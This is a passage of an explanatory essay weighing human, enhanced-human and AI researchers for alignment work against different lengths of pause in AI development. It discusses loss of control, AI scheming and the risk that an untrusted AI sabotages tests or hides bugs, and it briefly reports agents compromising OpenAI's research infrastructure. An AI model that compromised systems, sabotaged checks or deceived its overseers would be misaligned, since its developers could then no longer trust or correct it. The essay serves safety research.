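# Human, enhanced human and AI labour for alignment research under different degrees of restraint on AI development

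## What are the three sources of labour, and why does restraint matter to the choice?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Developers correct today's systems largely by having people judge their output, which works as long as people can understand it. This stops working with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that it had no way to control such systems. Researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act on aims that nobody meant them to have, people can no longer correct them or switch them off, and humanity ends up powerless or dead.

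Aligning AI may require a great deal of difficult research, possibly in a short time. Today's human researchers could do it, as could people whose abilities science has first enhanced, or AI systems themselves. These workers differ in how far anyone can trust them, how fast they think, how easily their numbers grow and how soon they could start. A choice that makes sense with thirty years available may be useless with eighteen months. Companies and governments may be able to change how much time there is by slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it, an ability known as capability restraint.

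### The frontier and the safety range

Most of the later comparison is based on a model that Joe Carlsmith set out in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Carlsmith is a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He writes in a personal capacity, but his employer sells AI labour, the kind he ends up favouring.

The model rates the power of AI systems on a single scale, with two points marked for each developer. The capability frontier is the most capable AI that the developer has built or deployed. The safety range extends up to the most capable AI that it could build or deploy safely. As long as the frontier is within the safety range, the developer is not risking loss of control. To reach superintelligence safely, someone has to extend the safety range to include it and keep the frontier within that range throughout.

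Three things decide whether that happens. Safety progress extends the range, for instance through better control of an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it could do if it went wrong. Risk evaluation locates both points, through tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of what the next system will be able to do. Capability restraint holds the frontier back, through a company's own caution, limits on chips and money, verifiable agreements, or law. Carlsmith compares the three to an expedition into a dark cave where toxic slime covers some of the surfaces. A heat-lamp melts the slime harmlessly, a weak flashlight shows where it is, and the explorers need the self-control to stand still until the way is clear. Restraint does not itself extend the range, so unless it is permanent, someone has to do the safety research in the meantime, and the choice between kinds of labour determines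 who does it.

The model simplifies a great deal. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, and what a firm could do safely without mistakes differs from what it would manage in practice. The biggest problem is that there are several developers. Each has its own frontier and range, so one firm's caution does not stop another from going ahead, and the fear of falling behind pushes all of them towards risk. Carlsmith concedes nearly all of this but keeps the model because it is simple.

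### Three kinds of labour, three paths

Alignment research developed through unenhanced human labour. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls the attempt to work out aligned superintelligence with that labour alone the "humans-only path". The word "only" now has to be read loosely. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people there still wrote most research code by hand at the start of 2025 and that Claude wrote almost all of it a year later. An AI that writes code to a researcher's plan is a tool, however capable, and the path remains a human one as long as people choose the problems, design the experiments and judge the results.

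On the AI-labour path, people first build an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such a system is called an alignment MVP, short for "minimum viable product", a term from Leike (2022), *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Many copies of it then do most of the remaining research. This does not require hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. People might still read the work as it appears and step in only when something looks wrong.

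Enhanced human labour is human work of much higher quality than anyone can offer today. It could come from biological interventions, from devices that connect brains to computers, or from whole brain emulation, which means running the structure of a particular human brain on a computer closely enough to keep that person's abilities and motives. The resulting person is called an emulation. On the enhanced-human path, people are enhanced first and then do the alignment research. There is no sharp line between the weakest enhancements and ordinary people using better tools.

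It may look odd to file an emulation with people. It runs on a computer, it can run fast, and an operator can copy it, none of which holds for a person with an improved biological brain. But Carlsmith sorts by motives. Enhanced humans appeal to people worried about alignment because they bring human motives with them, where developers have to instil motives in an AI by training. An emulation faithful enough to keep the original person's motives keeps that appeal. If the copying is too coarse and the motives get lost or warped, the reason for trusting the result has gone, and what remains is a fast, copyable mind with unknown aims. Carlsmith counts that as AI labour. Nor is fidelity on the first day enough, since the emulation also has to stay human in its motives over time. (Whether human motives are the safer ones to begin with is a separate question, on which he has doubts.)

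Carlsmith reasons that anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned AI of merely expert level, an "alignment MVP", and would then have its help with the rest. So whenever the humans-only path is possible, the AI-labour path is too, and it may also be possible in cases where unaided people would fail. This argument is a weaker guide to what will go right, because a developer that wrongly trusts its AI researchers may be worse off than one that never relied on them. The enhanced-human path matters most if today's people are not clever enough to build even the alignment MVP, or if the MVP could not finish the job. The other option in that case is never to build superintelligence.

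The sources of labour can also be combined. For example, AI labour might speed up the neuroscience behind brain emulation, and the enhanced people this produces could then do the alignment research.

### Where the framing came from

Proposals for these sources of labour predate the comparison between them. Leike proposed the alignment MVP in March 2022, when he worked at OpenAI. He argued that humans might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, so they should pursue the smaller goal of building an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He had two reasons for thinking this feasible. First, judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million machine-made proposals. Second, alignment research had more good projects than talented people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn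 computing power, and therefore money, into progress.

OpenAI made this company policy the following year. A new "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it at great scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. The team no longer exists, but work on the plan has continued. By January 2026 Leike considered the automated researcher "in sight", but he insisted that aligning systems beyond human understanding was still an unsolved problem.

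The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003, gave the opposite answer. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time, and made an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal. Two of its leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, went further, arguing that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, but should first enhance people, perhaps by emulation, and leave alignment to them. Soares also argued that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas success in emulating or enhancing a person is much easier to recognise. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares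 still treat enhancement as the most promising of several routes that avoid AI.

Carlsmith added a common framework for comparing OpenAI's plan with MIRI's. Both plans aim at what he calls a waystation, an intermediate goal that makes later progress easier. They disagree about which source of labour to secure first, and therefore about how long everyone else must hold back on AI development.

### Two feedback loops

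The wait matters because AI labour can go into either side of the model. On the capability side, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help more in turn, so each new system arrives sooner. There is evidence that this is already happening. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year, in large part because AI was speeding up the company's internal development. Although one doubling at one company is not explosive growth, it is no longer safe to plan on frontier AI advancing at the speed of human researchers.

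On the safety side, AI systems that are safe to use do alignment research, which extends the safety range until a more capable system is safe to use and can continue the research. There is also evidence for at least the first step of this loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced humans, though only on faults that existing benchmarks could already score.

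If AI labour advances the frontier while safety research still depends on scarce people working at human speed, the frontier will move beyond the safety range and keep going. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for disaster unless alignment needs only a little work. Slow development by default would also help, since people would have decades to do the research without anyone having to restrain development. Policy cannot bring about either condition, and Anthropic's pace makes slow development unlikely.

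That leaves two remedies, faster safety labour and a slower frontier, and each interferes with the other. Everyday alignment research looks much like everyday machine-learning research, as Leike acknowledged in 2022, so an AI that can do such alignment work may speed up the frontier more than it extends the range. He argued that machine-learning research was heading for automation anyway. Restraint also limits safety labour, because a cap on AI capability applies to AI alignment researchers too. People and emulations do not depend on the frontier in that way, although emulations would need a lot of computing power.

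### Five levels of restraint

The longer frontier AI development is paused, the more alignment research can rely on slower sources of labour. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the main ways to pause it, from one firm's decision to a worldwide regime. These can be sorted into five levels by how long a pause they allow.

| Level | Extra time | What would bring it about |
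|---|---|---|
| None | None | Every developer builds the next system as soon as it can |
| Months | Up to about a year | A leading developer burns a lead: it spends its head start on safety work instead of on more capable AI |
| A few years | More than one year, well short of ten | National regulation, joined to an international agreement that limits computing power |
| A decade or more | Ten years upwards | A lasting international halt that also holds back research on better algorithms |
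| Permanent | No end | Humanity gives up superintelligence |

A developer can burn its lead without anyone else's consent, but the time this gives is limited to the length of the lead. A developer can also drop out of the race, which frees its staff for safety research that others can use. This adds little time if the remaining firms carry on, so it does not count as a separate level of restraint. National law can bind all the companies in one country but leaves foreign ones free, so extending restraint from months to years generally requires several governments to act together. Carlsmith thinks a halt of a few years is achievable, but that one lasting several decades would be much harder to sustain. Only permanent restraint removes the need to align superintelligence, but it also gives up the benefits that a safe one would bring.

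The form and timing of restraint matter as well as its length. MIRI's halt would stop new development outright, while Carlsmith prefers a regime of checkpoints, where each further step needs approval and alignment research on real AI systems continues in between. This difference is vital for AI labour, because a ban that shuts down the necessary models and data centres also removes the AI systems that would use the extra time. Biological enhancement could continue under even the strictest ban. A year of restraint helps AI labour more if it comes late, when better AI researchers exist to use it, whereas people who hope to enhance humans want restraint to start early.

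A rough sum ties labour to restraint. Take the time until the workers exist, add the time they need for the work, and subtract the time until developers would reach the dangerous step anyway. What remains is the restraint required:

*restraint needed = wait for the workers + (work ÷ yearly output) − time until the step*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the next great step safe takes 3,000 researcher-years, and that unrestrained developers would take the step in two years. Five hundred human researchers starting today would finish in six years, so they would need four years of restraint. Twenty thousand AI researchers of human speed and quality, available in a year, would finish about two months after they start and need no restraint. Two hundred enhanced people, each doing the work of five ordinary researchers but not available for fifteen years, would finish in eighteen years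 and need sixteen years of restraint. If the capability loop brings the step forward to one year from now, the human and enhanced researchers would each need another year of restraint, and the AI researchers would need about two months.

Real research is harder to divide among researchers than this calculation assumes. Some experiments can't be shortened by adding people, and twenty thousand researchers may get in one another's way. The calculation also assumes that every researcher-year produces sound work, but the work of an AI that nobody can yet trust is worth little until someone has checked it, and that checking requires slow human labour.

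## Could today's human researchers do the work alone?

About 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, at 68 organisations. This estimate is based on staff pages and some guesswork. It includes alignment researchers, but also people who secure AI systems against attackers or test them for dangerous abilities. Around 500 others worked on policy and advocacy. The technical workforce was about half as large in 2022. It has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half years and would reach about 750 people in late 2026.

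More people than that contribute, because many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. Conference papers give a second measure. At the three main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, or from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers, and the 2026 figure leaves out one of the three conferences. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth is coming from outside the dedicated field. It is uneven growth, though. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only 34 were about deception and scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. (Much of the work on scheming appears in reports and blog posts, which these figures miss.)

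The field has plenty of applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Research fellowships, the usual way in, should train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about three times the existing workforce, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Research managers are especially hard to find, so organisations look for juniors who can already work with little guidance. Recent AI tools have shifted demand further towards senior people, and may also be removing the work in which juniors learn the skills they need to become senior.

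If growth held at 21% anyway, the workforce of 2025 and its recruits would put in roughly 5,000 researcher-years over five years and 18,000 over ten. The second five years would supply more than twice as many researcher-years as the first, which is one reason the human path gains so much from a long pause.

### Work that has to wait its turn

Even a far larger workforce might not finish much sooner, because some steps in research have to wait for others. Researchers can't design a fix before they know what went wrong, and they can't find out whether the fix still works on a stronger model until someone has built the stronger model. However many people join, a project takes at least as long as its longest chain of such steps:

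*time needed ≥ the larger of (longest chain of steps) and (total work ÷ number of researchers)*

If the 3,000 researcher-years imagined earlier include eight six-month steps that must be done in sequence, 500 researchers would need at least six years and 750 would need at least four. A team of 7,500 would also need at least four, because the steps alone take that long. In practice they might need longer, since every newcomer takes up the time of someone who already knows the work.

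### How far can people trust human researchers?

Human labour is attractive because we often have good reasons to trust the people doing it. Someone reading a colleague's paper relies partly on knowing that he wants the result to be right, or at least wants a reputation for being right, and is not secretly trying to ruin the project. Carlsmith calls judging research by who or what produced it process-focused evaluation, and examining the research itself output-focused evaluation. Most real judgements mix the two. In his example, checks on an employee's code may catch every honest mistake but miss a bug hidden on purpose, so the employer also needs some reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Employers usually have such a reason when the employee is human. Physics and biology have always relied on similar reasons to trust researchers, and their review methods have rarely had to withstand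 systematic sabotage.

Human researchers also think independently of one another. If one has a blind spot, rivals who studied elsewhere are eager to point out his mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one AI may all share the blind spot. Their independence is limited, since researchers read the same papers and often depend on the same funders. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 conference papers on safety, and the next largest philanthropic funder in ten.

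Honest researchers can all make the same mistake. Nearly all nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves must travel through a medium filling all of space, the luminiferous aether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found none. It still took until 1905 for Albert Einstein's special relativity to show that physics could do without the aether. Nobody had lied or sabotaged anything, and process-focused evaluation would have found nothing wrong. The field corrected itself because it could run an experiment whose result contradicted what everyone expected.

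Some alignment research cannot be tested by such an experiment. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and he rates humanity's record at this, in philosophy or in forecasting the future, as fairly weak. Alignment researchers still disagree about which alignment research is good. Yudkowsky complained, in a remark Carlsmith quotes, that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and still could not work out who was right, although both were honest. This may only reflect how young the field is. But if decades of further research would not settle the dispute, whoever is in charge could act on the wrong view after a pause of any length.

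Safety researchers at AI companies face a further strain because their employer earns its money from the systems they study. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. One resignation is not evidence that commercial pressure has distorted anyone's findings, and it shows independence of mind, since Coxon could leave and say why. A company may do more damage by ignoring sound findings than by distorting them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about problems that allow no second attempt, gives an example from Chernobyl. At least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a reactor of that type could explode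 under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the repair too expensive and instead prohibited those conditions in the manuals, but the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow this rule.

### If people could do it alone, could they also do it with AI?

Carlsmith's case for the AI-labour path does not depend on any low opinion of human researchers. Step by step, his argument runs:

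1. If people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, an AI that safely does expert-level alignment research.
2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build it with the help of alignment MVPs.
3. So if the humans-only path can succeed, the AI-labour path can succeed.

The first premise is close to true by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems would count too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to make safe. But building a weaker system first is only worthwhile if it is much easier to build, which is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that an AI able to solve a deep problem on which the best human researchers are stuck would have to be clever enough to be dangerous. If so, building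 the MVP already involves most of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this, since he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. The objection is also weaker if human experts could solve the problem given enough time, as the humans-only path assumes, because an AI would then only have to match them and work faster.

Developers may also have no intermediate system to stop at. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and within days it played better than any human. Its makers had no expert-level AI to help them write it. If somebody finds a learning method that does the same for general intelligence, developers will have an expert-level researcher only if they stop training early.

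In the second premise nearly everything depends on the word "safely". A genuine MVP does no harm and its research is at least as good as a human expert's, so people who could finish without it could also finish with it. But no developer can be sure that its system is a genuine MVP. Let *p* be the chance that people succeed alone in the time they have, *s* the chance that they succeed with sound AI help, and *q* the chance that the help they have decided to trust really is sound. If unsound help always ends in disaster, relying on AI is the better bet only when

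*q × s > p*, that is, when *q > p ÷ s*.

With eighteen months to go, people might have a 5% chance of success alone and a 50% chance with sound AI help. If unsound help always leads to failure, they should accept help that is more than 10% likely to be sound. With thirty years to go, the chances might be 60% and 80%, and the help would have to be more than 75% likely to be sound. These numbers are invented, and the assumption about unsound help is harsh, since people may catch an error before it does harm. Still, the more time people have, the better AI help has to be before they should rely on it, and Carlsmith's argument about what is possible leaves this out.

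Elsewhere in the essay he does say that with extreme amounts of restraint, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the most trustworthy labour, which for a while would plausibly be human. Even then, he would expect people to build an MVP first and leave superintelligence for later. He also thinks many objections to AI labour come down to a fear that its advocates will do too little human alignment research before relying on it. That seems a fair description of the dispute, since on either view people have to do the first part of the work.

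Even if AI help is sound, people who delegate research to it may come to understand less of that research and so lose the ability to finish the work alone, which the second premise depends on. Carlsmith worries about this "a bit" but expects the benefits to outweigh it as long as the AI behaves broadly as people intend.

### Are unenhanced people clever enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the humans-only path is not viable, even with extra time. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they argue that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI), but that three hundred years without retries would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) likewise concedes that no difficulty on its long list is impossible for "merely human science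 and engineering" with a century and unlimited retries. Their objection is that people cannot tell a correct solution from an attractive wrong one until they try it, and that with superintelligence the first serious failure kills everyone. They do not claim that the problem is too deep for human minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence from the history of science. Astronomers believed for well over a thousand years that the Sun goes round the Earth, and many gave this up only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter. Alchemists regularly convinced themselves that they were on the way to making gold. Scientists grow attached to their theories, and some never give them up, however strong the evidence against them. This is usually harmless because people can recover from most mistakes. In alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares say, people are not yet at the level where believing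 they have a solution is good evidence that they do.

Today's researchers might miss the right answer even if it is simple. Most early neural networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt the ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *AGI Ruin* predicts that people will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when they make the decisive attempt at alignment.

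Several researchers answered that people can learn a great deal before the decisive attempt. Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about what works. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the fault. Yudkowsky's side agrees that people will learn something but questions whether it will be enough. France had learned a lot from the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, but Germany still defeated it in 1940. A commenter on *Irretrievability* noted that Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and that it worked.

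The disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weak AI systems still holds for the first one that could take over the world. Historical examples can't settle that. Carlsmith gives some reasons to think that a good deal might carry over. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it had a real chance to, but people constantly make sound predictions about situations they have never tested. He is confident, for example, that his acquaintance Bob would not stab him if handed a butcher's knife, though he has never tried it. A superintelligence may also be much easier to contain if people only examine its internals. And engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely from research that they could check by experiment or mathematics.

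Carlsmith concedes that a superintelligence might sabotage the tests, and that building one safely probably takes deep understanding. He replies to the second point that people need not have this understanding themselves, since AI systems could do the building. That reply doesn't work on the humans-only path, where people would need the understanding themselves. The need for deep understanding is therefore a stronger objection to relying on human labour alone than to the plan he defends.

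Alignment researchers have one large advantage over ancient astronomers because they can look inside the thing they study, change it and run it again as often as they like. If they could do this for three hundred years, on ever more capable systems, they would not be short of evidence in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But a halt that also forbids experiments on capable AI would create that shortage. People would then spend the pause on conceptual research, which is the kind of research they are worst at evaluating.

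Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred remedy, making people cleverer first, also has a difficulty. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, to show that a mind can get such a thing right before experiments settle it, but Einstein was an unenhanced human. A long enough pause might produce a few more like him, although their colleagues would need some way to recognise them before the decisive test. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks a large supply of expert-level research could not solve the problem needs to explain why enhanced people would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. That is a reasonable hope, but there is no known example of such a person to support it.

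### When human labour would be enough

Alignment might turn out to require little work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds it at least plausible that AI systems trained by today's ordinary methods would go on following instructions even if they had the power to do whatever they wanted. In that case, a few hundred people might already have done much of the job. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field had about 300 technical researchers, is less optimistic about current methods but still describes alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem that far too few people were working on. The number of researchers has since doubled, but nobody has shown that present methods work for systems that people can no longer supervise.

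Superintelligence might also be far off even if nobody restrains development. Twenty more years of growth at 21% a year would produce a workforce of nearly 30,000, if the supply of senior people kept up. Human researchers would be well placed if the problem were fairly easy and they had fifteen years to solve it. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone can count on an easy problem or a long wait.

Otherwise, human researchers would need a very long pause. Carlsmith thinks they are so scarce and slow that harder versions of the problem would take them a very long time, and he doubts that governments could keep up a pause for decades, mainly because they would struggle to stop research on better algorithms. A pause that long would also leave time to enhance people, so unenhanced researchers might still not be the best ones to finish the work.

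## How much do speed and copying help AI researchers?

The human workforce takes about three and a half years to double. A company that has trained one capable model can double its AI workforce as soon as it has the chips, because each new worker is another running copy. AI workers also think faster and cost little, and an improvement to the model reaches every copy at once. These advantages help with different things. More copies cannot shorten a step that one worker has to take alone, and faster thinking does not help while an experiment is still running.

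### Speed, copies, cost and shared skills

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. It needs no sleep, so even at human speed it could work 168 hours a week, while a person works about 40. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that an AI worked on a programming task for 19 days without human intervention. This is 456 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks. AI models also read and write much faster than people, although that matters less when the agent is waiting for a program to finish.

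Copies have multiplied quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Hardware capacity for running more copies is growing too. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, November 2026), Jason Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

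Cost limits how many copies a company can run. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, had a bill of $1.3 million a month for 100 coding agents. That is about $13,000 each, or $3,000 after optimisation, as The Next Web reports in *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The 19-day run cost $2,600, less than six dollars an hour. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

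The newest models may not get cheaper, though. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage of computing power for agents' long tasks, which would push up the price of the best systems. Researchers also use a lot of labour when it is cheap. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million.

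Skills spread through an AI workforce far faster than through a human one. A person who learns something has to teach it to colleagues one at a time, whereas a company that trains a better model can replace every copy within days. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents stayed around $150 to $165 a day into July 2026, then rose to about $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Faults spread in the same way, since all the copies share their model's errors. Stoppages spread too, whereas a human field does not stop work because one of its members misbehaved. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

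In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a company that had fully automated its research could have the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. In raw labour, that equals a million researchers, compared with about 620 people in technical AI safety. No company has reached that point, and Greenblatt gave it a 25% chance of happening within four years.

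The number of copies, at least, is not extravagant. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Greenblatt guessed that an automated company might use a fifth of its computing power to run its AI workers. A fifth of Anthropic's spending would pay for about 50,000 of Steinberger's agents at $13,000 a month, or 220,000 at $3,000. A researcher of top human quality would presumably need more computing power than a coding agent does, but there is room for that in the sum. (Emulations would also run on computers and so share most of these advantages.)

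### The slow part of the work decides the result

A million researchers' worth of labour would not make research a million times faster, or even 50 times. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on reading, coding and analysis and 20 on waiting for experiments to run. An AI that works 50 times as fast gets through the 80 days' work in 1.6 days. The experiments still take 20, so the project takes 21.6 days and the speed-up is only 4.6. In general,

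*S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)*

where *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, *k* is by how much, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors.

| Share of work that AI speeds up (*f*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
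| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 80% of the work, going from 50 times human speed to infinite speed raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 5 times. If AI instead speeds up 95% of the work, 50 times human speed is enough for an overall speedup of 14.5 times. Once AI researchers are fast, the best way to get more out of them is to shrink the part of the work they cannot speed up.

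The formula treats the project as fixed, but researchers with fast assistants would change their plans. They might think for longer before each experiment, or run ten small experiments instead of one big one. Nobody knows how much difference this would make. Greenblatt's median guess was that full automation would make AI progress about 20 times faster for some months or years, which would require *f* to be about 0.97 at *k* = 50. In his more pessimistic case, progress hardly speeds up at all, because brilliant AI researchers spend their time waiting for the same limited set of chips.

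### What AI researchers have to wait for

Computing power for experiments is the obstacle that researchers discuss most. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes the finding that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went into experiments. Greenblatt models the dependence with a formula that economists use for production, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up:

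*pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45*

In this formula, ten times the labour with the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula sets no limit on the speedup, because it assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments, though with diminishing returns. Copies of an AI researcher also use chips that could run experiments, so past some point adding another copy slows the others down.

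When steps must be done in order, copying helps less than speed. In the earlier example of eight six-month steps, suppose each step takes four months of thinking and coding and two months of training runs. AI working at 50 times human speed would then cut each step to just over two months, and the whole chain from four years to about 17 months. Running 20,000 copies would not shorten it further unless some of them found a way to skip a step.

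People also have to check the work. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, over half needed at least one human intervention. If each of the 620 people in technical AI safety could check as much work as ten researchers produce, together they could check the work of 6,200 researchers, which is less than 1% of the labour in Greenblatt's forecast. If people step in only when something looks wrong, the research doesn't have to wait for them, but much unchecked work then builds on other unchecked work.

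Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. If a thousand copies work on the same problem, most will probably start with the same few approaches, so the thousandth adds little. Economists who model research often account for such duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of one half, chosen only for illustration, 20,000 copies would achieve as much as 141 researchers whose work never overlapped. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies different assignments or by mixing models from several companies. Duplication matters less for work that divides into thousands of known pieces, such as testing a model on every kind of dangerous request, than for finding new ideas.

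### How much has AI sped up the laboratories?

Evidence on how much of this labour turns into progress comes mainly from Anthropic. METR's estimate that the company had doubled its pace is based on an eleven-week investigation between August and October 2026, in which METR had access to unreleased models' scores and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

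Published estimates of the speed-up in AI progress vary widely. Anthropic's combined score across many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of METR's team settled on about two. They judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

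In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a much bigger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and its trial of AI tools from early 2025 supports that caution. Programmers in the trial thought the tools had made them about 20% faster when they had become about 20% slower. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But in May, METR (2026) still found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of judging such things.

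A twelvefold gain in desk work could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much labour would have to increase to produce that doubling. Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power for training. For software alone to double the overall pace, software progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this with each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers,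 and she doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

If Cotra is right, a roughly tenfold increase in effective labour has doubled the pace of progress. Karthik Tadepalli thinks even this overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and he calculates that counting this extra power cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the power used for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the power for experiments speeds up software progress by 37% with no extra labour. So a safety team that gets thousands of AI researchers but no more chips should expect a much smaller speedup than Anthropic's figures suggest.

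The acceleration may well continue. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters have also recently underestimated the speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

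### Does capabilities research gain more than alignment research?

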